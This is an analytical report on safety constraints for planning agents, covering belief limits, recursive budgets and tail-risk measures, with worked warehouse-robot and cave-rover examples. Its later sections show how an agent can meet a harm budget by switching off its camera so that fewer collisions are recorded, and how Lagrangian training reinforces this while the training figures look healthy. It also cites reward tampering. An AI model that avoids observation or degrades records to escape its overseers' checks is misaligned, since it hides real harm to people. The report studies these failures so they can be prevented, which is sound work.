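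A mining robot illustrates the rule. It faces one of two types of ore, the first with probability 0.9, and a drilling mode designed for one type fails catastrophically on the other. The robot also has a safe mode, which works 60% of the time and otherwise changes nothing, and a perfect sensor, which delays it by one step. Each step of delay halves the payoff. Without a guarantee, the best plan is to assume that the ore is of the first type and drill at once, for an expected payoff of 45, compared with 25 for sensing first.

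If every outcome has to yield at least 5, the robot can't guess, because a wrong guess yields 0. Its best plan is to try the safe mode twice and use the sensor if neither attempt works. This plan has an expected payoff of 37 and never yields less than 6.25. If the required minimum is 12, the robot can try the safe mode only once before it has to sense. The delay reduces the payoff from sensing, but the guarantee gives the robot a reason to sense anyway.

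### Charges that rise with belief

A designer can replace the sharp limit with a penalty that grows with the agent's belief in harm. The agent then maximises its reward minus the penalty. Whether the penalty rewards ignorance depends on the shape of its curve.

Let $\varphi(b)$ be the charge for an action that the agent believes will do harm with probability $b$. The charge is concave if, for any two beliefs $b_1$ and $b_2$ and any weight $w$ between 0 and 1,

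$$\varphi\big(wb_1+(1-w)b_2\big)\;\ge\;w\,\varphi(b_1)+(1-w)\,\varphi(b_2).$$

An observation replaces one belief with several possible beliefs that average out to it. If the charge is a concave function of the agent's belief, this can't raise the average charge for any given action, and it doesn't change that action's expected reward. An agent that observes and then acts as it would have anyway is therefore no worse off on average, and it may be able to choose a better action, so a concave charge never rewards ignorance. The same reasoning applies if the designer caps the average charge instead of subtracting it from the reward, because an informed agent can copy an uninformed one without raising its average charge.

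If the charge isn't concave, the inequality fails for some $b_1$, $b_2$ and $w$. Suppose an agent starts from the belief $wb_1+(1-w)b_2$, and an observation would move this to $b_1$ with probability $w$ and to $b_2$ otherwise. Suppose also that the agent has one worthwhile action and an alternative so bad that it never chooses it. The agent then acts the same way whether or not it looks, but its average charge is higher if it looks. So for every charge that isn't concave, there is at least one problem in which the agent gains by not looking.

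Three charges illustrate the test. Each is 20 when the warehouse robot is certain it will hit someone and 0 when it is certain it will hit nobody. The initial probability that a worker is present is 0.2, and the check always correctly shows whether one is.

| Charge | Charge for driving blind | Best result without looking | Best result with looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20b$ | 4 | 6 (aisle) | 8.8 | +2.8 |
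| $20b^2$ | 0.8 | 9.2 (aisle) | 8.8 | −0.4 |
| $20\sqrt{b}$ | 8.9 | 4 (detour) | 8.8 | +4.8 |

The linear penalty $20b$ equals, on average, a penalty of 20 for each person the robot hits. It is therefore equivalent to a penalty on true-state cost, which can't reward ignorance. The squared penalty treats a 20% risk as if it were 4%, so the robot is penalized less for being unsure. The square-root penalty treats a 20% risk as if it were about 45%, so the robot is penalized more for being unsure and has a strong reason to resolve its doubt. It also keeps a robot that has no way to look from entering the aisle at all.

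Under the squared charge, looking has two opposing effects on the robot's result. If the robot had to drive through whatever it saw, looking would raise its average charge from 0.8 to 4, a loss of 3.2. But looking also lets the robot take the detour when someone is there, which recovers 2.8 of that loss.

With an initial probability $p$, a perfect check under the squared charge is worth $20p^2-6p$, as long as a blind robot would choose the aisle. This is negative when $p$ is between 0 and 0.3 and positive when $p$ is above 0.3. So the robot could look every time in tests where harm is fairly likely, but would avoid looking in normal use, where harm is much rarer.

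A belief limit is an extreme case of such a charge, one that is zero up to the tolerance and prohibitive above it. If the tolerance is positive, the curve isn't concave, because it stays at zero and then jumps. At zero tolerance, the curve jumps immediately and then stays flat, which makes it concave. The test thus gives the same answer as Sulganik and Zilcha's condition.

### Blau's dilemma

Researchers in management science ran into the problem in the 1970s while working on chance-constrained programming. This is a method for finding the decision with the best expected result among those that have at least a set probability of meeting some uncertain requirement. A factory might use it to find the cheapest stock level that has at least a 95% chance of covering demand.

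Iskandar defines two measures of the value of information that analysts use to judge whether to collect more data before such a decision. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the value of learning the uncertain facts exactly, and the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value of seeing the results of a particular study. When there is no constraint, Blackwell's theorem ensures that neither is negative and that EVPI is at least as large as EVSI.

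In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, Blau (1974) constructed a chance-constrained example in which both rules fail. He gives the result in his abstract as 0 > EVSI > EVPI, meaning that the sample makes the decision maker worse off and perfect information makes them even worse off. He calls this an "apparent dilemma" and says he suggests a resolution.

The warehouse robot example can reproduce his ordering. With an initial probability of 0.2, a tolerance of 0.25 and a camera that detects half the workers but never raises a false alarm, the robot must take the detour on one trip in ten. This camera is worth −0.6 and a perfect one −1.2. The cameras with equal error rates give the opposite ordering, because their false alarms reduce the camera's value by more than their missed detections raise it. Under a belief limit, perfect information can be better or worse than a sample, and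 both can be worse than no information.

The replies disagreed about what was at fault. Charnes and Cooper (1975) faulted Blau's argument in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. According to their abstract, he derived results that he believed led to a dilemma, then raised various philosophical objections about Bayesian and classical statistics. They complain that he only sketched how these objections bear on chance-constrained programming.

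Hogan and colleagues (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, blamed chance-constrained programming itself. They compared it with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the decision maker can correct a shortfall afterwards at a cost. Their abstract drew on Garstka's distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence. They argued that a model loses much of its practical usefulness when chance constraints replace recourse, and concluded that chance-constrained programming is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

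According to the abstract of LaValle (1987), *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, Jagannathan proposed a repair in 1985. It used a utility function to turn the constrained problem into an ordinary problem of maximising expected utility, where the value of information behaves normally. On this view, the fault lay in treating the limit as a fixed rule instead of expressing what the decision maker wanted to avoid. LaValle objected that the new problem isn't equivalent to the original, so it doesn't refute Blau's example.

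Nau returned to the question of equivalence in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987). In his abstract, he attributes the trouble to any attempt to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming. He also says that he illustrates the difficulties with a numerical example, which the abstract of the journal version credits to Jagannathan.

Replacing the warehouse robot's belief limit with a penalty of 24 for every person it hits shows why equivalence is difficult to define. At a belief of $b$, the aisle is now worth $10-24b$ and the detour 4, so the robot prefers the aisle when $b$ is below 0.25 and the detour when $b$ is above 0.25. These are the same choices the robot makes with the limit, except at exactly 0.25, where the two options tie. But a perfect check is now worth +3.6, because it raises the robot's net result from 5.2 to 8.8.

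The limited robot loses 1.2 by making the same check. The difference of 4.8 is the harm that the check prevents, 0.2 people per trip at a penalty of 24 each, which only the other robot counts. The two robots choose identically between the aisle and the detour, so an analyst could tell them apart only by letting them choose whether to look. This supports LaValle's objection that the penalty removes the anomaly by changing what the robot is trying to achieve. It also supports Hogan and colleagues' suspicion of the constraint, since the limited robot's calculation leaves out the people the check would have spared.

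### Belief limits in planning software

Several planning methods for robots apply a safety limit to beliefs the robot may reach later, but they define the limit differently. *RAO* (Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) presents one of the best known, the RAO\* algorithm, for restoring power supplies and for autonomous science agents. The algorithm searches through future actions and observations for the best policy that doesn't randomise, and it discards branches that are too risky. Its measure of risk, called execution risk, is the probability that the agent will violate a safety constraint at some point from its current belief onwards.

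The effect on information depends on where the limit on execution risk applies, and later papers disagree about where RAO\* applies it. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) cites RAO\* as a method for chance-constrained POMDPs and states the constraint for that class of problems only at the initial belief. The copying proof covers this version, which sets a starting budget for the probability of failure. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) says that RAO\* enforces the constraint from every belief at which the agent still has to act. With a limit of 0.25, a constraint applied only at the initial belief would let the warehouse robot drive past a worker it had seen, since the average risk over all pictures is only 0.2. A constraint applied from every such belief would stop the robot,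 so it would do better without the camera.

Zhitnikov and Indelman propose a constraint with two parameters. The first, $\delta$, is the lowest probability of being safe that a belief may have. The second, $\epsilon$, is the share of possible observation sequences that may break this rule. A plan is acceptable if

$$\Pr\big(\text{every belief along the way has } \Pr(\text{safe})\ge\delta\big)\;\ge\;1-\epsilon .$$

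With $\epsilon=0$, no sequence of observations may lead to a belief below $\delta$. This is equivalent to a belief limit with a tolerance of $1-\delta$, except in when it applies. The warehouse robot's limit applies to its belief just before it drives, while Zhitnikov and Indelman's also applies to the belief after the agent acts and receives the next observation.

Their main example has three equally likely observations after an action. The agent believes it is safe with probability 0.1 after one of them, and is certain it is safe after the other two. The average is 0.7, so an ordinary chance constraint that requires a probability of at least 0.7 accepts the action. Their constraint, with $\delta=0.7$ and $\epsilon=0$, rejects it because one of the three beliefs puts the probability of being safe at only 0.1. They count this as an advantage because an average doesn't show how bad the worst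 case is.

If the agent in the example controls the sensor, it can make the forbidden action permitted by switching the sensor off, without changing the danger. With the sensor off, the agent has only one possible belief after acting, which gives a 0.7 probability of being safe, and the constraint accepts the action. The agent gains from this even though the observation would have come too late to affect the action. The same would be true of the warehouse robot if it used its camera only to check afterwards whether it had hit someone.

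Raising $\epsilon$ to one-third would make the action acceptable with the sensor on, because two of the three observations leave the agent safe enough. A positive $\epsilon$ can therefore remove the incentive, but only if it is at least as large as the share of unfavorable observations.

Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner approximates the constraint by simulating a limited number of observations. In the version with $\epsilon=0$, it discards an action as soon as one simulated observation leads to a belief below $\delta$. If one in five observations would do this and the planner draws five at random, it draws none of them about a third of the time. Whether the constraint rules out an action can therefore depend on how much computation the planner uses. The later paper *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) combines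 this type of constraint with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures by repeated simulation.

Zhitnikov and Indelman also criticise ordinary chance constraints for being harder to satisfy with longer plans, because the probability of staying safe throughout shrinks with every step. Their own limit tests each belief separately, so it doesn't tighten as plans grow longer, but risk can build up. Ten independent steps that are each 95% safe all meet a 95% requirement, yet the chance of completing all ten without harm is only about 60%.

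The constraint a method enforces can also differ from the one in its formal definition. Moss and colleagues define their constraint at the initial belief, but during its search ConstrainedZero applies a threshold at each belief it considers and picks only actions whose estimated probability of failure is below it. Because a strict threshold might rule out every action, the algorithm adjusts the threshold as it searches, though never below the designer's target. If an agent that plans this way gathers information that raises an action's estimated probability of failure above the threshold, it can no longer choose that action, even though the constraint as defined gives it no reason to avoid the information.

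Constraints on belief can also require an agent to gain information. In *Simplified Continuous High Dimensional Belief Space Planning with Adaptive Probabilistic Belief-dependent Constraints*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) apply their two-parameter rule to information gain, which measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty. A plan is acceptable only if the total gain along the route is likely enough to exceed a set amount. They use the rule for robots that map unfamiliar surroundings, where it can indicate when further exploration is no longer worthwhile. A robot that keeps its sensors off gains no information, so it can't satisfy such a rule.

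## Limits applied again after every observation

A starting budget never rewards the agent for not looking if it applies only at the start. If the budget must also hold after each observation, it becomes a kind of belief limit. One piece of bad news can then rule out a profitable action, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the news.

### A budget that holds at every belief

Ho and colleagues proposed reapplying the limit after every observation to fix a fault in the ordinary constrained POMDP. In their example, a cave rover has a cost budget of 5, and rocks would incur a cost of 10. The expected cost of entering tunnel A is 5 at the start. It rises to 8 if the sensor reports rocks and falls to 2 if it reports a clear tunnel, and the two reports are equally likely. When the budget applies only at the start, the best plan can still send the rover in after a report of rocks, because the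 two cases average 5. They call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction", since the rover exceeds its cost limit on purpose when it could have taken a safe tunnel.

Their alternative, the recursively constrained POMDP, requires that

$$W(h_t)+\gamma^t\,V_C^{\pi}(b_t)\le\hat c\qquad\text{for every history } h_t \text{ that the policy can produce.}$$

A history $h_t$ is the list of actions and observations before step $t$. $W(h_t)$ is the expected cost of the actions already taken, $V_C^{\pi}(b_t)$ is the expected cost of the rest of the plan given the current belief, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. At the start, $W$ is zero and the condition is the usual budget limit on the whole plan. From then on, the rest of the plan must fit within the budget minus the expected costs so far, whatever the agent has observed.

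The rule counts each action at the expected cost the agent calculated when acting, and later evidence doesn't change that figure. A rover that enters the tunnel believing there is a 0.5 chance of rocks, and then finds them, has still used only 5 of its budget. It therefore has a reason to avoid a reading only before it commits itself.

Randomising doesn't get around the rule either. If the rover picks a tunnel at random and gets tunnel A, the full expected cost of tunnel A enters $W$, and the rover has broken the limit. Ho and colleagues prove that if any plan satisfies the rule, at least one of the best plans involves no randomness.

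They compared the two kinds of constraint on six test problems. An established planner for ordinary constrained POMDPs broke the recursive rule, which it wasn't designed to follow, in 36% to 75% of trials. Their algorithm never broke it. In a version of the cave with three tunnels, the ordinary planner entered the most rewarding tunnel 51% of the time even after seeing rocks there. Its average reward was 1.61, at a cost of 1.01. Their algorithm never entered that tunnel, and its average reward was 1.03, at a cost of 0.44.

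### The cave with an optional reading

In these tests, the rover receives its readings automatically. Suppose instead that it can switch the sensor off, and that using the sensor carries no penalty. Tunnel A gives a reward of 12, and tunnel B, which has no rocks, gives 10. Without a reading, tunnel A has an expected cost of exactly 5, so both rules allow it.

| | Sensor off | Sensor on | Value of the reading |
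|---|---|---|---|
| Starting budget of 5 | reward 12, expected damage 5 | reward 12, expected damage 5 | 0 |
| Recursive limit of 5 | reward 12, expected damage 5 | reward 11, expected damage 1 | −1 |

Under the starting budget, the rover takes tunnel A whatever the sensor shows. Under the recursive limit, it must take tunnel B when the sensor reports rocks, which happens half the time, so its average reward falls to 11. It enters tunnel A only after a clear reading, when the expected damage is 2, so the average damage falls from 5 to 1. A rover that can choose whether to use the sensor leaves it off, and its average reward and damage are then the same as under the starting budget.

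Ho and colleagues don't make this calculation or discuss whether their rover would choose to receive the reading. This report adds the off switch to their example and takes the rewards of 12 and 10 from a simplified version of the cave that they use as a counter-example. In that version, the rover can approach the tunnels and receive a reading on the way, or take a bypass without one. The bypass earns 10. The rover earns 12 if it approaches and then takes tunnel A regardless of the reading. Both options have an expected cost of 5. Their recursive planner took the bypass in every trial. If it could have approached without receiving the reading, the same rule would have let it take tunnel A and earn 12, so the compulsory reading reduced its reward by 2.

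For a single choice of tunnel, the recursive limit is a belief limit with a tolerance of 0.5, because 10 times the probability of rocks must not exceed 5. On a longer mission, the tolerance shrinks as the rover uses up its allowance, which changes the value of the same 80% accurate reading.

| Allowance left when the rover reaches the tunnels | Without the reading | With the reading | Value of the reading |
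|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | tunnel A, 12 | tunnel A always, 12 | 0 |
| 5 to just under 8 | tunnel A, 12 | tunnel A only if clear, 11 | −1 |
| 2 to just under 5 | tunnel B, 10 | tunnel A only if clear, 11 | +1 |
| less than 2 | tunnel B, 10 | tunnel B always, 10 | 0 |

A rover that passes several such forks might ignore the sensor at the first, avoid it at the second and rely on it at the third. An engineer who tested the rover only late in its missions, when it had little allowance left, could conclude that it prefers to use the sensor.

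With an allowance of exactly 5, any reading more accurate than a coin toss lowers the rover's expected reward by 1, because even slight evidence of rocks pushes the expected damage over the limit. A reading that is right 51% of the time lowers the reward as much as a perfect one does, but it reduces expected damage only to 2.45, while a perfect one reduces it to 0.

### Planning again with the same limit

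An agent can also apply a limit repeatedly even though nobody specified that it should. Researchers still commonly define the constraint once. For example, *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) limits the expected cost from the initial distribution of states. But conventional online planners solve the problem again after each action, as *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (2026) notes. If a planner treats its latest belief as a new starting point and keeps the same budget, it applies that budget again after every observation.

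Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, deliberately impose a renewed limit. After every history the agent can reach, the expected discounted future cost must stay below a threshold set by the current state. Their agent sees the state directly, but the same rule could apply to a belief about the state. After a report of rocks, the cave rover could then enter tunnel A with probability 5/8, which would reduce the expected cost from 8 to 5. With the sensor on, it would earn 11.625 on average and its expected damage would be 3.5. The reading would still have a value of −0.375, but randomising would recover part of the loss.

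How an agent responds to a renewed limit depends on whether it foresees the renewal. Economists distinguish between naive and sophisticated agents. A naive agent makes the best plan by today's standards and expects to carry it out. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) defines a sophisticated agent as one that knows it will later want to depart from today's plan and can't commit itself to that plan. It chooses today's action by predicting what it will do later.

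The counter-example from Ho and colleagues shows what happens to a naive agent. At the start, the agent plans to approach the tunnels and take tunnel A whatever the reading, for a reward of 12. If the reading shows rocks, it plans again, finds that tunnel A would now break the limit, and switches to an alternative that earns nothing at that point. It would have done better to take the bypass. Their simulation of this example, with readings that are 85% accurate, gave these averages:

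| Agent | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its original plan | 12.00 | 5.19 |
| Plans again after the reading | 6.12 | 3.25 |
| Follows the recursive limit from the start | 10.00 | 5.00 |

The recursive planner acts like a sophisticated agent because it accounts for the later limits before it moves. It avoids the reading and earns more than the agent that plans again, but it causes more damage. In this example, the naive agent is safer because it doesn't foresee how the reading will restrict it. It would lose that protection if a designer gave it a better planner.

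Planning again isn't reliably safer, however. It lowered the average reward in five of the six test problems. In the smallest of the three rock-sampling problems, it also raised the average cost from 0.51 to 0.72, while the reward fell from 10.43 to 1.68. The agent in these tests subtracted its earlier costs from the budget. An agent that instead renews the whole budget each time can also overspend. If the rover faces two caves in a row with no sensor and a total budget of 5, it might plan to take tunnel A in the first and tunnel B in the second. After the first cave it has a fresh budget of 5 and takes tunnel A again, so its total expected damage is 10.

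### Strategic ignorance as self-control

Economists had already found that people who can't bind their later selves may refuse free information. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models a person deciding how much to consume of something that affects their future welfare. The person doesn't know how large the effect is but can learn about it for free. Their preferences are time-inconsistent, meaning that what they want for tomorrow differs from what they will want when tomorrow comes. Carrillo and Mariotti treat the person's successive selves as players in a game and show that, in some equilibria, each self stops learning once it holds certain beliefs. A review by Brocas and Carrillo (2000) also lists avoiding free information among the strategies that can be optimal for such people.

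An invented example shows how this could happen. Tomorrow, a person will choose whether to consume a treat that gives 1 unit of pleasure immediately and, with equal probability, 1.5 or 3 units of harm later. Today, the pleasure and the harm both lie in the future, so the person weighs them equally and wants to consume the treat only if the expected harm is below 1 unit. Tomorrow they will give the later harm only half its weight, so they will consume the treat if they expect less than 2 units of harm. If they learn nothing, they will expect 2.25 units and abstain, which is what they want today. If they learn that the harm is 1.5, they will consume the treat and, by today's weights, lose 0.5 units. If they learn that it is 3, they will abstain, just as they would have without the information. Today, they would therefore rather not know.

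Like the person, the cave rover avoids its sensor because it can't stop its later self from acting on the answer. But avoiding information leads the person to consume less and avoid harm, while it leads the rover to take the dangerous tunnel more often. Carrillo and Mariotti show that every equilibrium with strategic ignorance is better for the person's successive selves than the one in which they learn everything. This result doesn't carry over to a robot that endangers other people, because the model counts only the welfare of the person deciding.

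*Strategic Self-Ignorance* describes a human case closer to the rover's, in which people use ignorance as an excuse to overindulge. In an experiment with restaurant-style meals, 58% of participants ignored free information about calories, and those at risk consumed significantly more calories as a result.

### Averaging before measuring the tail

A related error can appear in a rule that the agent applies only once. Some designers want to limit the worst outcomes instead of the average, and one measure they use is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average damage in the worst fraction of cases. The result depends on whether they calculate CVaR from the true damage or from damage that the agent has already averaged over its belief.

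Suppose the rover always takes tunnel A. The true damage is 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, whether or not the rover's sensor is on. But the expected damage just before the rover enters is 5 without the sensor reading, and either 8 or 2 with it.

| Reading | Expected cost before entering | Average of the worst half of these costs | Average of the worst half of the true damage |
|---|---|---|---|
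| None | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 80% accurate | 8 or 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Perfect | 10 or 0 | 10 | 10 |

A rule that caps the third column at 6 lets a blind rover always take tunnel A but forbids an informed rover from doing so, even though both do the same damage. A cap on the maximum expected cost has the same effect. A cap on the last column treats both rovers alike. The proof for starting budgets covers this last cap if the designer applies it once, in advance.

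The error always goes in the same direction. Let $C$ be the true cost of a fixed plan and $Y$ what the agent observes, so that $\mathbb{E}[C\mid Y]$ is the belief-averaged cost. For the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_t\Big\{t+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-t,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Averaging mixes costs above any level $t$ with costs below it, so it can't increase the expected excess over $t$:

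$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mathbb{E}[C\mid Y]-t,\,0)\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-t,\,0)\big].$$

The belief-averaged CVaR therefore can't exceed the true CVaR. By the same argument, replacing an observation with a noisier version either lowers the belief-averaged CVaR or leaves it unchanged, so an agent can make a fixed plan look less risky by observing less.

A tail measure on beliefs can still be appropriate. In their work on robots that gather information, Zhitnikov and Indelman maximise value at risk, here the level that a plan's total return exceeds with a set probability. They apply it mainly to information gain, which is a property of the agent's beliefs, so averaging hides no underlying damage. Replacing information gain with damage averaged over the agent's beliefs would introduce the error.

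For collision avoidance, Zhitnikov and Indelman suggest calculating CVaR within each belief, over the states the agent considers possible. For the rover, the average over the worst half is then 10 without a reading, 10 after a report of rocks and 4 after a clear reading, so the danger shows up even if the rover takes no reading. But if the rule caps this average at 5 for every belief, the rule is equivalent to a belief limit with a tolerance of 0.25, and a rover that starts below 0.25 can still end up worse off by taking a reading.

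### A conflict between three requirements

A rule that limits expected cost cannot hold at every belief, tolerate some risk and also guarantee that it never rewards ignorance. Suppose harm has cost $m$ and the limit is $c$, with $0<c<m$. For a single choice, the rule then permits an action only if the agent's probability of harm is at most $c/m$. An agent that may take a profitable risk without checking can lose that permission by checking, because the result can raise its probability of harm above $c/m$.

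All three requirements can hold in a particular case, as they do when the rover has an allowance between 2 and 5. The argument shows only that a designer can't rely on this without knowing which risks the agent will face. A starting budget doesn't enforce the limit at every belief. A limit of zero allows no risk and, with imperfect sensors, rules out most useful actions. The recursive limit applies at every belief and allows some risk, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent won't be rewarded for ignorance.

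Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, proves a more general result about preferences. His condition concerns two plans that differ only if some event occurs. If the agent weakly prefers the first plan after learning of the event, it must also have weakly preferred that plan beforehand. Under some mild assumptions, an agent always welcomes more information if and only if this condition holds. The rover under a recursive limit violates it. After a report of rocks, it chooses "tunnel B if the sensor reports rocks, otherwise tunnel A" over "always tunnel A", but beforehand it would rather follow the second plan, which earns 12 instead of 11. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the rover because it covers preferences, not prohibitions, but the rover's choice between the plans reverses in the same way.

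The main argument for limits at every belief is that an average can hide an unacceptable situation. Gan and Mandal give the example of a robot that reaches a crowded area or a narrow passage near people. A low expected risk at deployment doesn't protect those people, so the robot should keep its future collision risk low from its new position. They make a similar argument about online services, whose operators continuously track failures against an "error budget" and may stop releasing new software when it runs out. An operator shouldn't let a service become so congested that too many failures are expected, even if the initial forecast was within budget. Ho and colleagues add that a stricter rule, which allows no violation in any outcome, is too cautious for an agent that is always uncertain about the state.

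These arguments are strongest when the agent doesn't control what it observes. The service's operators monitor it continuously, and Gan and Mandal assume that the agent sees every state. In one of Gan and Mandal's examples, the process starts in one of two states and then moves to a third, where a risky action earns a reward. The limit forbids any later cost after the first starting state but allows it after the second. An agent that remembers where it started can take the risk after the second starting state, while one that forgets has to refuse it every time and earns nothing. Forgetting doesn't loosen this limit, because the limit depends on where the process actually started. The rover can loosen its limit by switching off the sensor, because that limit depends on what the rover believes.

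The case for a starting budget is that it gives the agent no reason to avoid looking, and the designer can still reduce the damage by lowering the budget. With a starting budget of 1, the cave rover does best by switching on the sensor and taking tunnel A only after a clear reading. It then earns 11 with an expected damage of 1, the same as under the recursive limit with a compulsory reading. Without the sensor, it could take tunnel A only one time in five and would earn 10.4, so the reading is now worth 0.6.

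But a budget of 1 is right only for this sensor. If the readings were 90% accurate, entering after every clear reading would use only half the budget, and the rover would use the rest by entering one in nine times that the sensor reported rocks.

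## Costs charged only when harm is detected

A starting budget that limits the harm that actually happens gives an agent no reason to avoid looking for harm. But a constraint can't charge the agent for harm that nobody detects, so in practice it counts only recorded cost, the part of the true-state cost that a sensor, log or auditor registers. The agent's own sensors often supply much of that record, so the agent can meet its budget either by causing less harm or by recording less of it.

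### The warehouse robot and its records

Suppose the company gives the warehouse robot a starting budget of 0.05 units of recorded harm per trip. The company keeps the camera's pictures, which show every collision. When the camera is off, the company learns of only one collision in ten. As before, someone is in the aisle on one trip in five, taking the aisle earns 10, taking the detour earns 4, and the camera is free and never wrong.

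A robot that never looks can take the aisle on every trip. It causes 0.2 units of harm, but only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 units are recorded, well within its budget. A robot that always looks takes the aisle whenever it is empty. Its allowance of 0.05 also lets it drive past a worker it can see on one in four of the other trips. It earns 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 4 = 9.1.

| Robot | True harm | Recorded harm | Reward | Within the budget? |
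|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera off | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | yes |
| Camera on | 0.05 | 0.05 | 9.1 | yes |
| Camera on, pictures ignored | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | no |

Looking has a value of −0.9. Ranking the two permitted robots by recorded harm also puts them in the wrong order, because the blind one injures four times as many people as the other but has less than half as much recorded harm.

The last row shows why the copying proof fails. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the records capture a collision when the robot has looked, and $q_0$ the probability when it hasn't. For a robot that either always looks or never does,

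$$\mathbb{E}[\text{recorded cost}]=q\sum_{s,a}\Pr(s,a)\,c(s,a),\qquad q=q_1\text{ or }q_0,$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the true-state cost. The sum is the same whether the robot never looks or looks and ignores the picture, but $q$ rises from 0.1 to 1, so the recorded cost of the same driving rises tenfold.

The incentive to avoid looking comes from the difference between $q_1$ and $q_0$, not from incomplete records alone. Suppose the company kept no pictures and heard of one collision in ten whether or not the camera was on. Expected recorded cost would then be a tenth of the true-state cost, and the copying proof would apply. The robot would gain nothing by keeping the camera off, though it would still drive through on every trip because the budget would be far too loose.

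Lowering the budget reduces the harm, but by less than one would expect from the figures. A robot that can choose before each trip whether to look can use its budget in two ways. It can drive past a worker it has seen, which gains 6 in reward and adds 1 unit of recorded harm. It can also drive blind instead of looking and avoiding people, which gains 1.2 on average and adds only 0.02 units. Driving blind gains ten times as much reward per unit of recorded harm, so the robot uses its whole budget on blind trips. With a budget of 0.01, it drives blind on half its trips, earns 9.4 and causes 0.1 units of true harm, ten times the budget.

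To hold true harm at 0.05, the designer would have to set the budget at 0.005. That figure is right only while the company hears of one collision in ten. If the robot found an equally busy part of the building where the company heard of only one in a hundred, it could drive blind on every trip and still stay within the lower budget.

A budget on recorded harm gives the robot a different motive from a belief limit. Under a belief limit, the robot can no longer use the aisle once it knows that someone is there, even if nobody else ever sees the picture. Under the budget, it has reason to refuse a picture only if someone else can retrieve it. Trimmer and colleagues class this second motive as a strategic reason for ignorance, which arises when acquiring data also signals to others that one has done so. An engineer could test which motive a robot has by offering it a camera that keeps no pictures.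 If the robot refuses the camera, it is avoiding the knowledge itself rather than a record of it.

### How training can switch the camera off

Many methods of safe reinforcement learning enforce a budget through a penalty that they adjust during training. In a Lagrangian method, the agent learns to maximise its reward minus its recorded cost multiplied by a penalty weight $\lambda$. After each batch of trips, the method updates the weight:

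$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\text{average recorded cost}-B)\big\},$$

where $B$ is the budget and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. The weight rises while recorded cost exceeds the budget and falls while it is below. With a budget of 0.05 and $\eta=10$, the warehouse robot's training could go as follows:

1. The camera is on and the weight starts at zero. The robot drives through the aisle on every trip. Recorded harm is 0.2, which is 0.15 over the budget, so each update adds 1.5 to the weight.
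2. When the weight passes 6, hitting a worker costs the robot more than it loses by taking the detour, and it starts to avoid the people it sees. Recorded harm drops to zero and the weight drifts down again. It settles around 6, with recorded and true harm both averaging 0.05, as the designer intended.
3. The robot tries some trips with the camera off, as learning agents try many things. At a weight of 6, a blind trip scores 10 − 6 × 0.02 = 9.88 on average, compared with 8.8 for a trip with the camera on. Training reinforces the blind trips.
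4. Recorded harm is now 0.02, which is 0.03 under the budget, so each update takes 0.3 off the weight. After 20 updates the weight is zero. True harm has gone from 0.05 to 0.2.

If the robot tries both settings often enough, training will reinforce the one with the higher score, even if the robot doesn't understand that the camera feeds the records.

At a weight of zero, the robot scores 10 with the camera on or off, so it may drift back to using the camera. It then drives past workers in plain view, recorded harm jumps to 0.2, and the weight rises. At any weight above zero, the robot scores higher by switching the camera off again, because a blind drive is penalised a tenth as much as the same drive with the camera on.

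A weight above 60, ten times the level at which it settled in the second step, would keep the camera on. The method never reaches that weight because it raises the weight only while recorded harm exceeds the budget. An engineer who sees only the training figures would notice nothing wrong. Reward is at its maximum, recorded harm is under the limit, and the weight has fallen to zero, which normally means the constraint is easy to satisfy. A warehouse with perfect records and a worker in the aisle on only 2% of trips would produce the same figures.

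Some systems also train a model that predicts the cost of an action before the agent takes it. If the model is trained on the records, it underestimates the cost wherever harm goes undetected. Suppose two aisles are equally busy and ceiling cameras cover only one of them. After a thousand drives through each, with the robot's own camera off, the records contain about 200 collisions in the covered aisle and about 20 in the other. The model then predicts a tenth as many collisions in the uncovered aisle, and a planner that relies on the model sends the robot there. With more driving, the estimate for that aisle converges on 0.02 collisions per drive instead of 0.2, so a safeguard that makes the robot cautious where data are scarce will weaken as the data build up.

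The model goes wrong because it counts a drive with no record of harm as harmless. If the developers marked those drives as unknown, the uncovered aisle would no longer look safe, although the model could predict little about it.

### Closed eyes and taped lenses

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this problem with a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and might close its eyes instead of cleaning. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) formally analyzes a wider class of cases. It distinguishes altering the reward function from altering the information the reward function receives, and calls the latter RF-input tampering.

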